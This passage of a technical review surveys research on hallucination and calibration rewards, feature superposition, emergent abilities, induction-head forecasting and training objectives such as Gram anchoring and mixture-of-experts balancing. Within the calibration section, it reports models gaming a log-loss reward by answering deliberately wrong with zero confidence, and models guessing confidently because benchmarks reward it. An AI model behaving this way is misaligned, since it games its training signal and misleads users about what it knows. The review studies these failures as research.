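The 364 is the number of possible wrong dates for each person, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is. With s = 0.2 and a billion examples, the error rate is at least 18.9% minus δ. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors and often includes "I don't know".

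A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts the training text badly and so has a large calibration error δ. Calibration here means that the model's probabilities match the text. This is different from reporting confidence accurately, which a model can do even if it abstains on birthdays it doesn't know.

Later training can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) updated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and tested four frontier models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. They added a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The error rates in the table are calculated from the scores they report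 with and without a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Right with check (%) | Wrong with check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When each question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, versions with the check scored higher at every penalty. With no penalty, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than never answering, even though the question stated the penalty.

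The experiment shows which method scores higher, but not that different benchmarks would have led developers to train more cautious models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The theorem also does not explain why models invented references to books and articles, a prominent problem even though real references usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute the invented references to networks storing such facts unreliably.

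*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations. The first is a proof that no language model can be right on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and abstain on everything else, though it would be of limited use. The second is that people who rate answers prefer those that agree with them, which can operate alongside the guessing incentive.

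Recent models differ greatly in how often they abstain. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. Live in the Future reported that in April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. The test changed in between, so the two rates may not be directly comparable.

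### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state a confidence q along with each answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

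p² − (q − p)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model gets its highest expected score, p², by stating p as its confidence. It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. A model that is 30% sure scores 0.09 on average by stating 30% and −0.40 by stating 100%. Answering still scores slightly more than a non-answer with zero confidence, which scores 0, but users can now see that the answer is a guess.

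A proper scoring rule can still fail in this reward. If log loss replaces the Brier score, an honest answer at 30% confidence earns −0.31 on average. Whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a toy prediction task, a model trained with the log-loss reward did this almost every time and its accuracy fell to zero, while a model trained with the Brier reward reached 34.4%. On real questions, the log-loss model did not collapse, but it was slightly less accurate than the Brier model.

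In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

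| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets (%) | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1 | 0.31 | 54.0 | 0.35 |
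| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards gave nearly all its HotpotQA answers a confidence above 90%. The RLCR model used the full range of confidence levels and was about one point less accurate. Little of the improvement in calibration came from RLCR's prompt, which also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty. Giving the same prompt to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis had an error of 0.09.

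On mathematics, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The improvement was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose error fell from 0.36 to 0.23 on HotpotQA. Two methods from 2026 build on RLCR. *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains models to describe a whole distribution of possible answers.

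### What calibration does not guarantee

A calibrated model can be wrong often. A model that gives every answer 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone pick out the right answers. Good calibration can also be a coincidence. On one of Damani and colleagues' datasets, all the models were right about 90% of the time. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards stated 85–100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated there.

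The confidence a model states can differ from the confidence implied by its probabilities, because a stated percentage is just more generated text. Pretrained Qwen2.5 models were generally well calibrated when Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed. The pretrained model in the table above had a calibration error of 0.53 when it had to state its confidence as a number, although it answered different questions and reasoned first.

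A model's stated confidence can also differ from the probabilities it gives its answer tokens. Damani and colleagues measured how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one. After training on right-or-wrong rewards, the model's stated confidence scored 0.50, no better than chance, while its token probabilities scored 0.72. Both were badly overconfident, but the token probabilities still helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

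A model trained to predict its own accuracy may fail to do so on new subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The estimates tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on other subjects they tracked how strongly the model favoured one answer, whether or not it was right. On those subjects, a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer would therefore report high confidence in it.

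## Model size, shared features and sudden abilities

Developers have difficulty predicting what a larger model will be able to do. They can forecast its average loss fairly well, because loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as models grow, but it is less clear how far that curve also predicts a model's abilities or internal structure. The answer depends partly on how networks fit many features into a limited number of dimensions.

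### Storing more features than dimensions

Language models need to represent far more words, names and topics than they have hidden dimensions. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Each feature xᵢ is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

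h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h has fewer dimensions than x, and each column of W is one feature's direction. The loss is squared error weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network could store one feature and drop the other, or it could store both by using W = (1, −1), which gives h = x₁ − x₂ and, with no bias, the outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is active, with the same value, they are 0 and 0.8. The reconstruction fails only when both features are active and cancel each other.

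In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the average loss when each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Dropping one feature gives a loss of p. Sharing the dimension gives a loss of 2p², because errors occur only when both features are active, and then both outputs are wrong. At p = 0.05, the losses are 0.05 and 0.005. Sharing gives a lower loss whenever p is below one half, or below one third if the network outputs the dropped feature's average value instead of zero.

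The saving depends on the ReLU, which turns the unwanted negative output into zero. Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions. For the same reason, a linear probe can miss features stored this way. In the two-feature example, the best linear probe explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains about 95% at p = 0.05.

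Five features can share two dimensions if their vectors point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If the vectors have length 1 and one feature is active with value 1, its two neighbours each receive interference of 0.309 and the other two features each receive −0.809, before the bias and ReLU. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative bias can remove the positive ones. The bias also lowers the active feature's output, but lengthening the vectors can raise it again. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, the active feature comes out as 1 and the others as 0. A weaker activation of 0.5 still comes out too low, at 0.28.

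How a trained network arranges features depends on how often they are active. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network gave each of the two most important its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

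The loss function can also determine whether features share units. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which a network with 50 hidden units had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When the researchers raised the errors to a power between 2.5 and 8, it spread its error almost evenly across all the features. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven units and each unit served 10 to 12 features. This is probably because higher powers penalize one large error more heavily than many small ones.

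The number of features a layer can hold depends on how later layers read them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most k features are active at once, the layer's width must grow nearly as k² for every feature to be read linearly. With more complicated decoding, the width needs to grow only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. In both cases, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the width.

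### Why loss might fall as one over width

Superposition is one explanation for why wider models have lower loss. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a similar toy model and used weight decay to control how much its features overlapped. With strong weight decay, the network stored the most common features and dropped the rest. The loss then came mainly from the dropped features, so how quickly it fell as width increased depended on how common those features were. When they instead pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, the network stored all the features with some overlap. The loss then fell roughly in inverse proportion to width for a wide range of feature frequencies.

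The 1/m comes from geometry. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in m dimensions they average 1/m. The squared dot product of two such vectors pointing in random directions therefore also averages 1/m. The squared error from interference is proportional to these squared dot products, so doubling the width m halves this part of the loss.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and found that the squared overlaps between the models' output weights also fell roughly as 1/m. To the losses they fitted

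L = C/mᵃ + a constant,

where the constant covers whatever does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47% of the width-dependent loss, compared with 50% in the idealised case.

In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues caution that a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism. The overlap measurements cover the output weights and do not show why loss falls in the whole network. Other mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues mention a model in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent noise, which averages out as 1/m. They also point out that wider language models usually have more layers, which may account for some of the improvement. A stronger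 test would check whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature frequencies.

The 1/m rule also holds over only a limited range within the toy model. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (September 2026), Guo, Liu and Gore trained networks on 10,000 equally common features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks stored some of these interchangeable features and dropped the others. Wider networks stored a growing share, until at a critical width they stored them all. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, but storing one adds less loss as the network widens, because interference falls.

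The critical width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. Here that is 50 × log 200, or about 265, times a constant of order one. Below the critical width, the loss falls slowly as width increases, even though the number of stored features grows substantially. Above it, the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to width. Uneven feature frequencies raise the critical width and lower the loss.

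### A smooth loss and a jump in accuracy

An ability can also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) coined the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that only larger models have. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

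If each token has probability p of being right, an answer that counts as correct only when all ten of its tokens are right has probability p¹⁰ of being correct, as with the ten-step solutions in reinforcement learning.

| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
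| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the exact-match score from 35% to 90%, but reduces the average number of wrong tokens by less than one.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gave a point only if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of edits needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With larger test sets, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. For Google's LaMDA models, replacing multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score removed the sudden jumps in performance.

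Tokens are not independent, but accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. Steady improvement can therefore look sudden, though this does not mean that all improvement is steady. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes from later research that some jumps persist under continuous metrics.

### Induction heads

The best-studied abrupt change inside language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that selects earlier positions and copies information from them. An induction head uses this to continue repeated sequences. If a story has mentioned "Zora Quill" and the word "Zora" appears again, the head makes "Quill" more probable. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers:

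1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Quill" now holds the information that "Zora" came before it.
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Zora" attends to positions that hold this information. It finds "Quill" and raises its logit.

This resembles the two-step lookup that models learned on star graphs when trained with multi-token prediction. It works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that the model never saw during training.

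Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, visible as a bump in the loss curve. The models acquired most of their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, during the same period. The researchers measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is only correlational.

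The choice of metric cannot explain this transition, because the transition appears in the loss itself and in the attention patterns. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar match on an artificial task, where the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction circuits formed. Earlier in training, heads in the first layer had helped to lower the loss through their direct path to the output. By the end, removing that path reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A falling loss can therefore hide a change from one mechanism to another, as in grokking.

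### Loss thresholds and random seeds

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes research from 2024 which found that abilities follow pretraining loss more closely than parameter count, and that many seem to appear once the loss falls below a threshold. If so, a small model trained for longer can gain the same ability as a larger one by reaching the same loss. This makes forecasting easier only after some model has crossed the threshold, because its location is unknown until then. The link between loss and ability is also only statistical, since two networks with the same loss can work differently inside.

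Chance also affects when an ability appears. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

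For example, suppose a model's chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average over many runs rises steadily, but the most common outcome changes from failure to success between the second and third sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see a sudden jump, at a point that depends partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues found some seeds whose results improved smoothly with size and others whose results jumped, even with the same data and settings.

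The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. Some of the change with size was still abrupt, since no model with fewer than three layers handled the longer numbers reliably, while successful runs became common among deeper models. A model can therefore be large enough to learn an ability but still well below the size at which most runs learn it.

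To test larger models without training each one from scratch, Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values. They trained 80 versions on each of several mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the versions formed two clusters, one still near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. When MMLU exceeded 20% of the data, all 80 versions scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently with only 10% MMLU data. The smaller model's loss on the correct answers also formed two clusters. Resetting two layers only approximates independent pretraining, and much of the difference in scores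 comes from learning an answer format rather than knowledge.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Forecasts of task performance are much less reliable than forecasts of loss, according to research reviewed in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). One reason is that fine-tuning and other later training can change a model's scores without changing its pretraining compute. The paper therefore estimates the high end of the scores that models reach after this training, rather than a single expected score.

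Other methods look for signs of an ability in models that seem to lack it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes two from 2024. PassUntil measures small models' very low chances of solving a task, which researchers can then extrapolate to larger models. Snell and colleagues fine-tune small models on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. They use this shift to predict the scale at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

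For induction heads, more precise forecasts are possible. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the number of weight updates before the heads form:

U = exp(13.26) / (B^0.37 C^0.62).

B is the number of passages in each batch and C is the length of each passage in tokens. When C is 1,024, a B of 16 gives about 2,800 updates and a B of 512 gives about 780. The larger batch needs fewer updates but more text, about 407 million tokens compared with 46 million. Model size made no significant difference in models with 50 million to seven billion parameters.

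Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. However, the amount of text per update ranged from about 500 tokens to two million, and over such a wide range a high correlation is possible even with sizeable errors for individual models. The formula also applies only if the heads form. They did not form with passages of 16 tokens or fewer, and whether they form also depends on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably the second follows the first.

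Training data and task can change whether longer passages speed up or delay the emergence of induction heads. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula, making passages four times longer reduces the number of updates needed by a factor of 2.4. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time to emergence grows with the square of context length, so the same change would multiply it by about 16. They studied a minimal artificial task and a modified transformer. In ordinary text, longer passages give the network more tokens and more repeated pairs to learn from in each update.

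A formula based only on training settings gives the same forecast for every seed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts individual runs from when the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit, forms. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on the same artificial language, changing only the seed. They learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Runs in which the head formed earlier generally learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head's formation gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training needed.

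A training-loss threshold chosen with hindsight ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, and by then the change was already under way.

Howe used half of the runs to set a 300-step forecast window and tested it on the other half. In further tests, the forecasting rule was fixed before new models were trained under different conditions.

| Test | Forecast window | Runs inside the window |
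|---|---|---|
| Remaining runs, same settings | 300 steps | 15 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition in the data | 300 steps | 10 of 10 |
| New artificial language | 300 steps | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's time | 5 of 5 |

The last test used a proportional rule because the fixed delay had failed. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between the appearance of the previous-token head and the copying ability. Across 80 runs, however, the head appeared after about 84% of the time needed to acquire the ability. If the head appears at step 5,000, the rule predicts the ability at about step 5,950, with a window from 5,550 to 6,800.

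A forecast also should not predict abilities that never arrive. Howe tested this by training models that could not learn induction, either because the data contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer. The previous-token head did not form in these models, so there were no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in its own right. The head now formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, so using it to predict induction gave a false alarm every time. Requiring early signs of copying as well as the head removed these false alarms. In models that could learn induction, the combined signal gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

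The previous-token head also forms first in public language models. In the Pythia models, it had appeared by 1.07 billion training tokens, when induction was still almost absent. By the next published checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, both the induction heads and the copying ability were strong. The smallest model later lost part of its induction ability, so an ability that appears as forecast may not last.

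All of Howe's forecasts for individual runs concern one ability in small models, and researchers already knew which circuit comes before it. Most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Developers also usually train a frontier model only once, so they have no repeated runs to calibrate a forecast and no matching models without the ability to measure false alarms.

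## Choosing objectives for efficiency and predictability

Besides predicting what a network will learn, developers can influence it by adding a term to the objective, or constraining the weights during training, to favour a particular internal structure. Researchers have used such changes to restore lost detail in a large image model, to let parts of language models specialise, and to train small language models whose workings people can trace. Each change lowered accuracy, reduced speed or required more compute.

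### Image features that decay during training

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a 6.7-billion-parameter image model from Meta, trained on well over a billion unlabelled images. The model divides each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and produces one vector per patch, plus a summary vector for the whole image. An image-level loss trains the summary vector, a patch-level loss trains the patch vectors, and a small regulariser spreads the features apart.

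The model's features kept getting better for classifying whole images as training continued. But segmentation performance, which depends on labeling every pixel, declined after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. The patch vectors had grown more similar to the summary vector and so carried less information about their own part of the image. At 200,000 steps, each patch mainly resembled related patches, but by 600,000 steps it also resembled many irrelevant ones. The objective included the patch-level loss throughout, but the image-level loss had come to dominate.

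The researchers' remedy, Gram anchoring, turns the Gram matrix from a measurement into a loss. Here the matrix holds the dot products between the patch vectors of one image, scaled to length 1. Let X_S be the table of patch vectors from the network in training and X_G the table from an earlier checkpoint, called the Gram teacher. The new term is

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

the squared difference between the two matrices, summed over all entries.

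Suppose an image has two dog patches and one grass patch. In the earlier checkpoint, each dog patch has a similarity of 0.1 with the grass patch. If both similarities rise to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the loss is 4 × 0.5² = 1, because each of the two dog–grass pairs appears twice in the matrix. Rotating all three vectors together doesn't change the loss, so the features can keep changing as long as the relations between patches stay the same.

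The researchers added this term only after a million steps, but segmentation improved markedly within the next 10,000. It improved further when they gave the Gram teacher images at twice the resolution and then smoothed its feature maps by shrinking them to the normal size. The segmentation score in the table is the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Depth error |
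|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000 | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

The Gram term lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points and took extra compute, because a second network had to run on each image. At double resolution, that network processes four times as many patches. The term also depends on a good earlier checkpoint to serve as the Gram teacher. A checkpoint from step one million gave worse results because its own patch features had already decayed. When the researchers trained smaller models to imitate the finished one, the patch features did not decay, so they left the term out.

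Others have since adopted Gram anchoring. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, used it for its last 20,000 training steps. But *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the benefit depends on the size of the network and the choice of anchor. With an anchor from an older DINO model, a medium-sized network became much better at matching corresponding parts of different views. A larger network kept more information about appearance in its deep layers but did not consistently get better at matching. Gram anchoring does not guarantee better matching because its formula compares patches within one view and does not constrain how they relate to patches in another.

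### Letting experts specialise

A mixture-of-experts model contains layers with many parallel subnetworks, called experts. A small router gives each expert a probability for each token, then sends the token to the few experts with the highest probabilities, such as four out of 160. The model can therefore store many more parameters than it uses on any one token. Unless something in training corrects it, the router tends to pick the same few experts. Those experts then get more training, which makes the router even more likely to pick them.

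Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss,

L_balance = N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts in equal use, the loss is 1. If one expert gets every token with probability 1, the loss is 4. The gradient passes only through Pᵢ, because fᵢ is a count. Training therefore lowers an expert's probability more strongly the more tokens it already receives.

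The effect of this formula depends on which tokens developers count. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most open-source training software counted them within each micro-batch, the few passages a processor handles at once. These passages often come from a single domain. Suppose a router splits code equally between experts 1 and 2, and prose equally between experts 3 and 4. In a micro-batch of code, f and P are both (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so the loss is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. A micro-batch of prose also gives 2. Over the two micro-batches together, every expert has a share of 0.25 and the loss is 1, the same as for a router that ignores the subject. Balancing within micro-batches therefore penalises specialisation even when all the experts receive equal shares of the tokens overall.

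To fix this, Qiu and colleagues combine the counts from all processors before computing the loss, which requires exchanging only one number per expert. When there are too few processors to cover a whole batch at once, a buffer adds up the counts over several rounds. The table compares narrow and wide balancing. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Parameters, total (active) | Passages counted together | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
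|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion (0.6) | 4 | 7.347 | 48.97 | 21.30 |
| 3.4 billion (0.6) | 512 | 7.198 | 49.84 | 25.40 |
| 15 billion (2.54) | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99 | 48.07 |
| 15 billion (2.54) | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78 | 54.28 |
| 43 billion (6.6) | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98 | 42.08 |
| 43 billion (6.6) | 128 | 5.779 | 57.30 | 46.32 |

The experts also specialised more by subject with wide balancing. Many received over 20% of the mathematics tokens, whereas with narrow balancing no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. Qiu and colleagues measured specialisation only by how often the router chose each expert, so the result does not show what the experts compute.

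Counting more tokens also makes the estimate of each expert's share less noisy, which could have explained the gain. To test this, Qiu and colleagues computed the shares from a random sample of the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. In the smallest model, perplexity was 8.041 with this sample, compared with 8.038 for the whole batch and 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches. The variety of the tokens therefore matters more than their number. Giving the micro-batch loss a smaller weight barely helped.

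The timing of wide balancing also mattered. In one set of runs, perplexity was 7.199 with wide balancing from the start, 7.383 with narrow balancing throughout, and 7.283 with a switch from narrow to wide after a tenth of training. The router's early choices therefore seem hard to undo.

The main drawback of wide balancing is slower training. Because some processors get more work than others at any moment, each training step took 5.8% longer for the largest model. Adding back a micro-batch loss at 1% of the main loss's weight reduced this slowdown to 2.6%, and perplexity rose only from 5.779 to 5.795.

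Another remedy drops the balancing loss, which can conflict with the language-modelling loss. Instead, it adds a bias to each expert's score when the router selects experts, and adjusts that bias according to how often the router has chosen the expert. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that this method balances the work better as the model processes more samples together. The method is just as sensitive as the balancing loss to which tokens are counted. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the model's perplexity fell from 8.521 to 8.080 when the counts came from 512 passages instead of four.

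### Networks with few connections

Specialised experts can still be hard to understand. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, note that the units inside them still respond to many unrelated inputs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to get simpler units by removing most of the connections between them. Their models, trained at OpenAI on Python code, keep the usual cross-entropy loss, but after every update the training program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights it keeps falls gradually during training, from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

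Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, so spreading one concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections. To test whether this produced simpler mechanisms, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same pretraining loss.

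One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
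3. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit tracks nested lists by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

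Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its ability and its interpretability. But according to Barez and colleagues, keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

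A sparse model might instead help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained pairs of models together with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A test on a second task had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) pursues a related aim by breaking a trained model's weights into sparse parts.

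Limiting active neurons may hurt performance less than removing connections. In the main model of Korznikov and colleagues, trained on short children's stories, each layer has 8,192 hidden neurons, but only eight can be active at once. They scored each neuron by having a language model describe what activates it and then use the description to predict its activity on new passages. The predictions were 86.6% accurate, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model had eight times as many hidden neurons as that dense model, but width alone does not explain the result, since a dense model of equal width scored 66.7%.

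Developers may also need to control only one concept. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* tested whether this was possible in a tiny network that compresses and reconstructs colours. One loss term pulled colours labelled "red" towards a chosen point, while others encouraged vivid colours to lie in a plane and spread out. The other hues formed a colour wheel around red, even though pure red received its label only half the time. Colours have an unusually simple geometry, and the drawbacks of adding such a term to a language model are unknown.

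### Testing a new objective

A new term can lower its own loss without producing a better network. The following tests would catch most of the failures described so far:

1. **Match loss and compute.** Compare models with and without the term at equal loss, to see whether it changes the internals of equally good predictors. Then compare them at equal compute, to see what it costs.
2. **Use several seeds.** Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end up with different abilities.
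3. **Measure the intended structure directly.** Use new data, since classes that collapse to points on training images may not do so on test images.
4. **Test transfer.** Cosine softmax beat plain softmax on ImageNet but did much worse at recognising car models.
5. **Intervene on the structure.** A probe may find information that the network does not use.
6. **Look for a cheaper way to satisfy the term.** For example, a calibration reward based on log loss can favour deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

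Weight-sparse training has had several of these tests. It does well at equal loss, where its circuits are much smaller, but very badly at equal compute. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeated the comparison on stories instead of code. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third only some of them did, and the difference was smaller. The replication is useful but does not measure how much the result varies between seeds. Korznikov and colleagues' 35 models can't be used to measure that variation for sparse activations either, because they all share one seed.

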